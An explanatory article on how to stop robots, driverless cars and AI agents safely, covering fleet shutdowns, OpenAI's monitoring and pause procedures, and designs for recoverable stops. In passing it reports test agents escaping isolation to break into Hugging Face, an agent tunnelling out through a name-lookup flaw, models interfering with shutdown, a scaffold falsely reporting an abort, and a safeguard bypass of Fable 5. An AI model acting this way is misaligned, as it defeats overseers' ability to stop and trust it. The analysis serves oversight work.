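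If the suspected cause is right, the cars lost their connection but could probably still see and steer. A mandatory Chinese standard, which its drafters completed in June 2026, would require cars to cope on their own when the connection is unstable or remote help fails. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. He says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't count as able to drive without human backup.

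### Robots that need power to stand

Many robot arms have brakes that lock their joints when the power fails, so cutting the power in a category 0 stop leaves the arm holding its position. A walking robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints. If its knees give way when the power is cut, its body can drop a metre in about 0.45 seconds, too fast for a person beside it to get clear. Locking the joints wouldn't reliably prevent a fall, because a robot that freezes mid-stride will topple unless its weight happens to be balanced above its feet.

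A category 1 stop suits this machine better. The robot could finish its step, lower itself into a crouch and then switch off. But crouching could crush someone's arm underneath the robot, much as pulling over injured the woman under Cruise's car. The robot also can't crouch safely if the fault is in its balance software.

The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting a separate safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. This seems sensible, since a rule that treats losing power as safe doesn't work for a machine that needs power to stay upright.

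### Choosing the stop to fit the condition

The EU's rule requires only that a system halt in a safe state, so engineers have to work out which state is safe. One method is to list the conditions a machine might be in and compare the dangers of continuing and stopping in each. The table does this for a driverless taxi.

| Condition | Danger of continuing | Danger of stopping on the spot | Reasonable response |
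|---|---|---|---|
| The car has lost its connection but can see and steer | It can't get help with the next problem | Another vehicle hits it, or passengers are stuck in traffic | Drive to a safe place and park |
| A traffic light is dark and remote help is slow | It hits crossing traffic | It blocks the junction | Cross when the way is clear, or park before the junction |
| The car has hit something it can't identify | It drags a person | It blocks a lane | Stay still until someone has checked |
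| The car can no longer see the road | It hits something | Another vehicle hits it | Brake in its lane with hazard lights on |

The car also has to recognise which condition it is in, and it will sometimes be wrong. After a collision, let p be the probability that someone is under the car, D the harm from dragging that person, and B the harm from blocking the lane until someone has checked. Moving is better only if:

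p × D < B

If dragging a person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for two minutes, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 100,000. The chance can hardly be that low when the car has just hit an unidentified object.

B depends on how long the check takes and how many other cars are stopping. Waiting for remote help would have done little harm in Cruise's case, but the same practice caused much of the trouble during San Francisco's power cut. Engineers therefore have to assess what happens when the whole fleet stops as well as when one car does, much as Facebook needed a plan for its name servers losing every site at once.

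A safe state also has to last. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the 2026 Fourth of July holiday. A car waiting for help may need to leave while it still has enough charge to reach a parking space.

People may not use the right response even when it has been chosen in advance. Pilots are supposed to climb away and try again when their approach to a runway is unstable, but they do so only about 3 percent of the time, according to a study that Perez cites. The industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

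### Why machines still need a simple cut-off

A more elaborate stop has more ways to fail. If a controlled stop needs five parts to work, and each works 99 percent of the time independently of the others, the stop works only about 95 percent of the time. A stop can also go wrong when every part works. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in Cruise's car, which carried out the wrong manoeuvre as designed.

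Attackers can target the software too. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Its creators had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state.

These are good reasons to back up the elaborate stop with a simple cut-off, rather than rely on the cut-off alone. If a timer removes the power after one second whether or not the braking has worked, a failed category 1 stop becomes a category 0 stop one second late. Schneider Electric describes the controlled part of its category 1 stop as not safety-relevant, so the protection has to come from removing the power. Similarly, a spring-loaded relief valve opens under pressure without any software. The cut-off has to be independent of the system it backs up, because a single bug could otherwise disable both.

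A robot arm moving at two metres per second could still travel two metres before the timer cut its power, so a machine that works close to people may need a shorter delay or an immediate cut-off.

The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes emergency stops as a backup rather than a primary means of reducing risk. Barriers and safe distances should protect people before anyone presses the button. These protections are especially important around a walking robot with faulty balance software, because someone may have to cut its power even though it will fall. People need to stay far enough away that it can't land on them.

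## Shutting down a whole agent or model service

A software agent's model may run in one company's data centre and its scaffold on another company's server, while programs and helper agents that the agent started earlier run elsewhere. An operator can intervene at any of these points, but each intervention can leave other parts running. Cutting the power to a robot arm, by contrast, stops the whole arm because all its motors depend on one supply.

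### What each stop leaves running

Perez points out that a model can only request actions, so an operator can block an email without the model's cooperation by closing the mail account or cutting the connection. But in a table comparing agents with escalators, chemical plants and railways, Perez concludes that halting an agent at one site doesn't halt the whole system. The developer, the company using the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it.

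The table below applies this to six places where an operator might intervene.

| Point of intervention | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model inference, which generates the model's output | New decisions and tool calls | Commands already running, scheduled jobs, and a scaffold that switches to another model |
| Scaffold | The agent's loop | Programs it launched and helper agents on other machines |
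| Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys | New requests that need them | Requests that outside services have already accepted, and local work |
| Network access | Contact with other machines | Local programs, and remote jobs that the agent started earlier |
| Delegated agents | The helpers' work | The main agent, which may start new helpers |
| Scheduled jobs | Future runs | A run that has already begun |

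Suppose an agent is running a shop's spring sale. It has started a program that lowers prices in the database, asked a helper agent to buy advertisements, and scheduled a mail service to email 40,000 customers at 9 a.m. At 8:50, someone notices that the discount is 90 percent instead of 9 percent and cuts off the model. The price program keeps running because it doesn't need the model. The helper may keep buying advertisements if it uses a different model. The email goes out at 9 because the mail service already has it. Revoking the agent's mail password at 8:55 wouldn't stop the email, and it would leave the scaffold unable to cancel it.

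Stopping an agent can also start new work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Engineers often build such programs for good reasons, such as having a backup take over when the main system crashes. Suppose the shop's agent sends a signal every minute, and a monitoring program launches a replacement after three missed signals. If an operator kills the agent at 8:50, a new one with the same faulty instructions will be running by about 8:53. Lu proposes disabling the waiting task before stopping the agent. If the service has to keep running, a trusted replacement should take over first.

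### Coordinated shutdown

Stopping all of an agent's work requires knowing what it has started. Lu proposes that the software around the agents keep a record of all the work they start or delegate, including scheduled tasks, and of the permissions they use. When a stop order comes, a shutdown controller uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and settings that could restart the work. If other agents have already acted on those instructions, the controller may have to stop those agents too.

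The agents must not be able to change the record or the controller. In experiments, some models have interfered with mechanisms meant to shut them down, so a stop that relies on the agent's cooperation isn't enough.

A separate program then checks for processes still running, tasks still waiting and permissions that still work. It can do this without interpreting the agent's task. A separate program is needed because the one that failed to stop something may not detect the failure. Joshi found that a scaffold had reported aborting a command that was still running. Lu recommends stopping first in an emergency and checking afterwards.

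Lu designed this for test environments, where the evaluators control most of what an agent can reach. A shop doesn't control its advertising company and may not learn that a helper agent has placed an order there. The article doesn't test the design, so it doesn't show how complete the records would be in practice. If records are missing, the operator has to either let unknown jobs run or stop a lot of unrelated work.

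The controller also has to check who is giving the order. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most prominent shutdown of a commercial model so far began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off everyone. Perez cites an Axios headline reporting 90 minutes' notice.

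Anthropic couldn't switch off a model for foreigners only, so many Americans lost access under an order that didn't apply to them. Similarly, an operator with incomplete task records has to stop unrelated jobs.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government hasn't published the order or disclosed a specific national-security finding, so outsiders have little evidence to judge whether the danger justified such a sudden stop.

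The effects on services that depended on the models are also poorly documented. Anthropic thanked users for their patience during "this disruption" but gave no figures for interrupted jobs or lost work. The withdrawal stopped model inference, the first row in the table above. Customers' scaffolds, passwords and scheduled jobs would have stayed active unless the customers disabled them too. Programs would have received errors unless they had a fallback model to continue with. If an agent had charged a buyer for an upgrade but not yet delivered it, the buyer would have had to wait until somebody finished the job another way.

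Ninety minutes is long enough for many agents to finish a job or reach a sensible stopping point, but only if their operators hear about the deadline. The shutdown probably did less damage because businesses had had only three days to build anything around the new models. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anthropic promised access "as quickly as possible" to customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, but gave no date. Until 7 July, many subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

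The service also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also produced the extra false positives mentioned earlier. A job that ran on 11 June could therefore be refused on 2 July. Developers who had paused their agents needed to test them again before relying on them, even if their own software hadn't changed.

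### How OpenAI stops its own models

OpenAI's problem a few weeks later was that it didn't know its agents needed stopping. During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as Perez recounts. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems but couldn't shut them down, because they ran on OpenAI's computers.

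According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. By 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for stronger security. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

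The same statement describes a new alert procedure. Automatic detectors examine the model's internal activity as it writes each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

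This seems a sensible default, because a long investigation leads to a pause instead of giving the model more time. But the two half-hours together still let an agent run for an hour after the first sign of trouble. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

Stopping an agent can take hours even when detection works. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent training on a search task used a flaw in the environment's name-lookup system to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run lasted about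 two hours too long. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers to the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's current approach. If monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet, the system now pages security staff and stops the job automatically. If this had been in place in September and detection had taken just as long, the run would have ended after about 15 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

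The stop goes through a central system that connects all research workloads. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay to caching. The servers store a copy of each job's permission to run and take up to 35 seconds to detect that the permission has been withdrawn. OpenAI is trying to reduce this lag to zero, though in September nearly all the delay came before the decision to stop.

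Control Room fails closed, so if it breaks, the models' output stops too. A bug in this one system could halt all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models at once, as the bugs at Cloudflare took down many websites. That risk seems acceptable for research, where a halt delays experiments, but a halt would do much more harm in a system serving the public.

The 35 seconds refers to model output, so it doesn't show how quickly a program that an agent had already launched would stop. OpenAI also did not say in its August statement whether the paused runs kept their progress. Training programs usually save checkpoints at regular intervals, which limits the loss, but an agent's half-finished experiment may be harder to resume.

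### What the law requires

OpenAI designed these procedures largely on its own, because the law gives little guidance. The most specific rule is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, under which the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The supplier must build this in, and the company using the system must assign someone to oversee it.

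Perez objects that the Act doesn't settle who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what follows if the stop fails or comes too late. A separate article requires companies to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it poses a risk, but it sets no conditions for restarting it. The words "safe state" are still useful, because if the shop's agent fell under the Act, a button that cut off the model and left the 9 a.m. email waiting would arguably not satisfy them.

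A US bill introduced in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" is misleading because it makes a question of authority and evidence sound like a search for a reliable switch. As of October, Congress had passed no law creating a general power to halt AI systems. The June order against Anthropic relied on export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners. This helps explain why the halt depended on users' nationality, even though anyone could have exploited the reported weakness.

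Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when to resume.

Aviation law is much more developed. When the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The regulator lifted the ban in November 2020 but required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly again. A similar order for AI models could forbid new jobs at once, give running agents a short time to reach a safe point, and name the repairs that would end the ban. The extra time wouldn't suit every emergency, since an agent breaking into another company's systems shouldn't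 be allowed to finish.

Railway regulators have also learned to look at what happens after a stop. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and applied too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure, so the pressure leaked away and the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

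The Canadian government responded with rules for securing parked trains, including a ban on leaving locomotives unattended on main track while coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. An agent's scheduled jobs and active passwords also need attention after a stop, because an agent that looks idle can still have work waiting to start.

### Missing stops and harmful ones

Most of the failures in earlier sections involved a stop that did some damage, but Perez's study of real incidents suggests that the lack of a stop may be the bigger problem. The study began with about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Two language models from different companies independently classified each case, using rules Perez had fixed in advance. They recorded what stopped the system, who stopped it and, if nothing did, whether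 anything could have. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 cases Perez analyzed, nothing stopped the system.

With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had some practical means of intervening but no clear authority to use it, so better engineering would do little to help. With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing. Stops were more common among more autonomous systems, which Perez treats as an early sign of the problems that agents will bring.

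Fixing the rules in advance prevented Perez from adjusting them to get a striking result, and using two companies' models reduces the influence of one model's quirks. But both models can make the same mistake. For example, if the reports on an incident don't mention that a company later withdrew its system, both will probably record that nothing stopped it. The database also contains only reported incidents, so it usually misses stops that worked well enough to prevent any harm.

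The 80 percent figure also doesn't show how many of those harms a stop would have prevented. Switching off an image generator doesn't remove a deepfake that thousands of people have already copied. The study didn't set out to count harmful stops, either. A double charge after an interrupted job would probably be recorded as a billing error and never reach a database of AI incidents. The study is good evidence that harmful AI systems often run without anyone stopping them, but it can't establish how the damage from missing stops compares with the damage from bad ones.

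People also fail to use the stops they have, as happened in the death on the escalator near Boston. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, it stopped within about two minutes. One case can't prove that the campaign worked, but it suggests that making people more cautious about stopping machines could lead to deaths.

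### When to stop at once

An operator who has time can shut a system down in order, starting with whatever might cause trouble if the agent disappeared. The question is whether the system will do more harm during that time than an abrupt stop would. Let h be the harm it does per minute, t the extra minutes that an orderly shutdown takes, and d the extra damage from cutting it off at once. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, an immediate stop is better when:

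p × h × t > d

Suppose the shop's faulty discount loses $5 on each order, and 20 orders come in every minute. An orderly shutdown takes ten minutes, during which the shop loses another $1,000. An abrupt stop leaves 30 orders half processed, which cost $20 each to sort out, or $600 in total. If someone has confirmed the mistake, the shop should stop at once. An orderly shutdown would be cheaper if it took only three minutes or, on average, if only one in ten such alarms were real.

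The numbers are rarely this clear. An agent that has gained access it shouldn't have may do nothing for an hour, or it may copy every customer's records in the next minute, which nobody can undo. When the possible harm is large and irreversible, even a fairly small chance of it justifies an abrupt stop. Lu would end a test whenever the agent could affect real systems or people outside the test, exceeds the agreed limits, or can no longer be monitored properly. The last condition makes sense because an operator can't estimate what an unobserved agent might do.

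The damage from stopping a system also depends on what it is doing. OpenAI can pause a research run over an unresolved alarm and lose mainly time and computing power. Shutting down a model that thousands of businesses use could interrupt jobs at each of them. If an agent controls the cooling of a chemical reactor, cutting it off without a replacement could be worse than almost anything the agent was likely to do.

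A stop can also be broader than the danger requires. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, faulting the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued another order to the same effect. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over their automatic steering, the company sent a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. If an operator can remove the dangerous ability and leave the rest working, d is much smaller.

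When the government stopped Fable 5, both the danger of leaving it running and the harm of stopping it were in dispute. If Anthropic is right that other available models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm, and it would have been better to leave it running while the company trained the new classifier. The government may have had evidence of a greater danger that it couldn't publish. Even then, unless it expected an attack that evening, it could have given Anthropic's customers a few hours to finish their jobs.

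## Designing a stop that leaves work recoverable

It is easier to decide to stop a system abruptly when the stop will do little damage, and developers can reduce that damage in advance. They can choose the points where an agent stops, record each action before it happens, prepare ways to undo it, and revoke the agent's authority before cleaning up.

### Stopping at chosen points

The programming language Java once had a command, `Thread.stop`, that halted running code at whatever line it had reached. Java's developers first advised against using it and later removed the ability. OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) explains why.

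A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program. Threads share data, so a thread locks the data it is changing to make the others wait. Suppose a thread was moving $100 between two accounts. It locked both and subtracted the money from one, but `Thread.stop` halted it before it could add the money to the other. The command also released the thread's locks, so other threads could read the accounts with $100 missing. No warning appeared, and the effects might not show up until hours or days later.

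`Thread.stop` raised an error that the thread could catch, so in theory the thread could have repaired the accounts before it ended. OpenJDK calls this impractical because the error could arrive almost anywhere, which would have forced programmers to prepare for it throughout their code, and because a second stop could interrupt the repair.

The recommended replacement is cooperative cancellation. The program sets a variable, often called a flag, to request a stop. The thread checks the flag regularly and exits in an orderly way. In the example, it would check between transfers, never during one. A thread that is waiting for input can't check the flag, so the program also sends it an interrupt, which ends the wait. Code that receives the interrupt but can't handle it has to pass it on, or the stop request will be lost.

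An agent's scaffold can lose a stop request in the same way. If the code around a tool catches the cancellation and returns an ordinary error, the model may try the tool again.

For an agent, a good stopping point comes after the scaffold has saved the result of one tool call and before it starts the next, because the session history is then complete and no action is in progress. A slow tool needs its own stopping points. For example, a tool that updates 50 servers could check the stop flag after each server and save a list of those it has finished. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) identifies seven points in an agent's work where software could intervene, starting when the agent forms a plan. Besides ending the run, an intervention could defer an action or narrow the agent's permissions.

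Cooperative cancellation fails if the code never reaches a stopping point, perhaps because it is stuck in a loop. OpenJDK suggests tricks for particular cases, such as closing the network connection a thread is waiting on, but says no technique works in general. A waiting thread that doesn't respond to interrupts wouldn't have responded to `Thread.stop` either.

A system also needs a hard stop that works from outside the program. On Unix systems, the command `kill -9` makes the operating system end a program without running any more of its code. In Joshi's tests, a command kept running after Ctrl-C, but killing the scaffold's engine stopped it. But a hard stop can interrupt a transfer halfway through, so the system must also be able to repair the damage when it restarts.

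### Software that only stops by crashing

In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed building internet services that stop only by crashing and start only by running their recovery code.

"Crash-Only Software" argues that every program needs to recover from crashes anyway, because they are unavoidable. A separate clean-shutdown procedure adds code and bugs. With one in place, programmers are also more likely to keep important data in memory for speed, assuming the program will have time to save it. Recovery code usually runs so rarely that its faults stay hidden, as happened with Cloudflare's kill switch, but a crash-only system runs its recovery code at every start.

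Restarting a system cleanly can take longer than restarting it after a crash. In what Candea and Fox call a casual comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart cleanly and 48 seconds after a crash. Red Hat Linux 8 took 104 seconds to restart cleanly and 75 seconds after a crash. Neither system lost important data in these tests.

This design requires programs to keep everything important in a database or other store that can survive a crash. A scaffold built this way would save the session history and the job's progress as it went, so a fresh copy could take over after a hard stop.

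Candea and Fox were thinking of services that handle many short requests inside one data centre, but an agent's job can last for hours and change systems that belong to other companies. After restarting the scaffold, an operator still may not know, for example, whether a payment service charged the customer.

### Recording each action before it happens

A scaffold can narrow down what happened before a stop by keeping an intent log. Before each action, it saves what it is about to do, including the inputs and any idempotency key. It marks the action as sent just before sending the request, then saves the result when the reply arrives.

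Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system for running agents that works in a similar way. The table adapts its recovery rules.

| State of the log | What may have happened outside | What to do after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | Nothing | Continue from the last finished step |
| Action saved but not marked as sent | Nothing | Send it, or drop it if nobody needs it any more |
| Marked as sent, no result | It failed, took effect, or is still on its way | Ask the service, or repeat the request with the same key |
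| Result saved | The log contains the answer | Use the saved result and don't repeat the action |

The scaffold has to save the "sent" mark before it sends the request. If it sent the request first, then crashed before saving the mark, the log would have no record of the request, and the recovery code might charge the customer again. A crash between saving the mark and sending the request only leads to an unnecessary check.

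Zhang's system never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a stopped program as proof that an action didn't happen. It checks with the outside service if a developer has written code for that. Otherwise it leaves the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the action, and a longer job can flag the problem for a person. An unknown outcome also uses up any one-time permission. If a manager has approved a single $500 payment and the reply goes missing, the agent can't use that approval to try again. Some jobs will wait for a person even though nothing went wrong, which seems acceptable for payments but excessive for opening a support ticket.

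### Why a checkpoint isn't enough

Many scaffolds save checkpoints, but a resumed job may not continue exactly where it stopped. LangChain's *Durable execution*, part of the LangGraph documentation, explains that the program goes back to an earlier starting point and replays the steps from there.

Suppose a developer writes one step that charges the customer and then opens a ticket. If the program stops while opening the ticket, it will run the whole step again when it resumes, including the charge.

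LangChain tells developers to wrap each action that has side effects in a separate task. When the program replays the job, it fetches the saved results of finished tasks instead of running them again. Developers should do the same for anything random, such as generating an idempotency key, so that the replay uses the same key.

If the program stopped before saving a result, the scaffold has nothing to fetch, so it still has to follow the rule for actions it sent without getting a result.

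Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back old permissions. If an operator revokes an agent's access to payments on Monday, restoring Sunday's checkpoint shouldn't give that access back. Zhang's system checks restored permissions against the current ones and leaves out any revoked since the checkpoint.

### Undoing finished steps

Sometimes a stopped job shouldn't continue, perhaps because the customer has cancelled the order. The scaffold then has to deal with the steps already completed.

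Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, addressed this problem for databases, where a long job could hold on to data and keep shorter jobs waiting. A saga is a long job divided into smaller transactions, each of which takes effect separately. The database either completes them all or runs compensating transactions to make up for those that it completed. If the job has finished steps T₁ to Tⱼ, the compensations run in the opposite order:

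T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, then Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The order in which the scaffold undoes steps matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. To cancel the upgrade job after the deployment, the scaffold would remove the update, close the ticket and then refund the charge. If it started with the refund and stopped there, the customer would keep the update without having paid for it.

Compensation rarely restores the world exactly as it was. Staff may have read the ticket, and the refund will appear next to the charge on the customer's statement. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's actions into four classes:

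- Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file.
- Some have an exact inverse, such as creating a file that the agent can delete.
- Some can only be offset, usually at a cost, such as a booking with a cancellation fee.
- Some can't even be offset, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has carried out an action, no planning method can avoid the cost of offsetting it, or reverse it if it is irreversible. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it leads to useful advice. Developers who want more flexible agents should add better ways to undo actions and leave irreversible ones until late in the job.

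When instructions change partway through a task, an agent may need to undo only some of its work. Zhai and colleagues have the agent go back only to the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions. In tests with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, this gave results of about the same quality as starting again, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. A language model decides which actions conflict, so it could miss a conflict and leave an outdated action in place.

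A scaffold can avoid having to undo most file changes by letting the agent work on a copy. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a system that adds an agent's changes to the permanent workspace only after they pass a set of checks, and discards failed attempts.

### Holding back what nobody can undo

An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have read the original. The scaffold therefore has to delay actions that compensation can't fully undo until the job is reasonably certain to succeed.

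*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can undo an agent's unfinished work. A small program called an adapter stands between the agent and each tool, and a developer labels each tool according to whether its effects can be reversed. If the agent is booking a holiday, Atomix reserves the hotel immediately and records how to cancel it. When the agent tries to send a confirmation email, Atomix holds it and returns a message that the email is queued. If the flight booking then fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the hotel.

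Before releasing the email, Atomix stops the agent from adding to the group of actions and waits until no earlier job can still change the same data. This prevents one agent from confirming a booking that another is still changing.

The researchers tested Atomix with GPT-4.1 on simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop. They gave each tool call a 30 percent chance of a fault, and counted a task as a success only if it left no duplicates or unfinished changes. In a separate experiment, they abandoned jobs 100 times for each of five reasons and counted the emails sent that should have been held back. The table compares Atomix with some of the alternatives.

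| Method | Tasks completed cleanly | Unwanted emails out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 53% | 200 |
| Compensate in the manner of a saga | 7% | 400 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 |

The first column is based on 30 tasks per method, so Atomix beat checkpoints by a single task. Its main advantage over them is in the second column, because replaying a job can send the email again. The email counts don't measure failure rates for real systems. For each reason, a method either always sent the email or never did, so 400 out of 500 means the saga method failed for four of the five reasons.

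Two other methods also sent no unwanted emails after the researchers wrote extra code for the email tool. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix is easier to set up because it needs about 17 lines of code per tool instead of 30 or 50. All the methods delivered the 500 emails that were supposed to go out, so Atomix did not avoid unwanted emails by blocking everything.

Atomix increases the processing time per step from 0.8 to 7.7 millionths of a second. This hardly matters because a tool call typically takes at least a twentieth of a second. An email may have to wait for the rest of the job to finish, which is a more noticeable delay.

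The protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers mislabeled some actions, 17 irreversible actions went through in 200 trials. Atomix also has to release a job's irreversible actions one after the other, so if a job has two and the second fails, the first has already happened. Only the outside services could prevent this, by agreeing to carry out both actions or neither.

Developers without such a gate can still put irreversible steps at the end. The upgrade job already sends its email last. It could also reserve the customer's money first and collect it after delivery, which many card payments allow. A stop in between would then leave a reservation to release instead of a charge to refund. But some irreversible actions have to come early. For example, an agent that needs a supplier's quote to place an order has to email the supplier first.

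### Leaving the undoing to separate code

An agent that has just failed at a job may not be the best judge of how to clean up afterwards. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves the cleanup into separate code that developers can add to existing agents.

RAC logs each tool call as pending, completed or failed. After a failure, it retries if the error looks temporary, then asks a language model to suggest another tool. If neither works, it undoes every completed action, starting with the most recent, and adds a summary to the agent's history. The agent can then decide what to do next without planning the recovery.

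In the hardest test, an agent tried to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. The researchers ran each system three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. RAC succeeded twice, and SagaLLM, which plans the whole job and its compensations in advance, succeeded once. An ordinary agent never succeeded, even with instructions on how to recover.

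With the more capable GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs, including RAC. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucinations were the cause. RAC's recovery partly depended on a language model, which by default in these tests worked out which tool undoes which. A developer can specify the pairs instead, for example by adding "cancel_flight" to the definition of "book_flight". This seems much safer, though the researchers didn't report this version's results for the group booking.

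RAC completed 99 percent of a set of telecoms support tasks. SagaLLM completed 2 percent and handed most of the rest to a person, which also counts as a success in the test.

The researchers describe RAC as 1.5 to 8 times better than SagaLLM in speed and token use on complex problems, but individual results varied more widely. RAC used about 10,000 tokens on one planning task where SagaLLM used 250,000, and twice as many tokens as SagaLLM on the group booking. The researchers also had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the original might have performed differently.

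RAC's most serious weakness is that it assumes a tool has no side effects if it can't find a way to undo them. RAC was designed this way because many harmless actions, such as printing a line of text on a screen, have no opposite. But sending an email has no opposite either, so RAC could send one, undo everything else and treat the rollback as complete. It would be safer to treat every unlabelled tool as irreversible until a developer marks it as harmless, which takes some work but only once per tool.

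### Taking away authority before cleaning up

Before anyone cleans up after a stopped run, they have to make sure it can't do anything else. Otherwise it may create new problems as fast as they fix old ones.

*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes RETIRE, a system developed at NVIDIA that applies this principle to the servers that run language models. Suppose a user corrects a coding agent while the model is still working on the old instructions. The scaffold cancels the old request and sends a new one, but some of the old text may already be waiting for delivery, and the processors may still be working on the rest. Some of the server's work on the old request is also still useful, because the old and new prompts probably share many files.

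RETIRE gives each attempt a version number and handles the change in five stages:

1. It raises the current version number. From then on, the server rejects output from the old version, including text that is already waiting for delivery.
2. It stops the old version from starting more work and ends its current work at the next safe point.
3. It finds the completed calculations that also apply to the new prompt and checks that the old version can no longer change them.
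4. It starts the new version from those calculations.
5. It frees the old version's remaining memory in the background.

The new version doesn't have to wait for the last stage. But it can't safely reuse the old calculations until the second stage is complete, because the old version might still be changing them.

In 18 ordinary cancellations without RETIRE, programs received a total of 170 tokens of obsolete text after the change, compared with none when RETIRE was used. When the model was partway through reading a long prompt, RETIRE shut down the old work in 129 milliseconds instead of 3,213. In a test that combined this quick shutdown with reuse of earlier work, the new version produced its first token 17.1 percent sooner than after an ordinary cancellation and a fresh start. The checks slowed uninterrupted text generation by about 1 percent.

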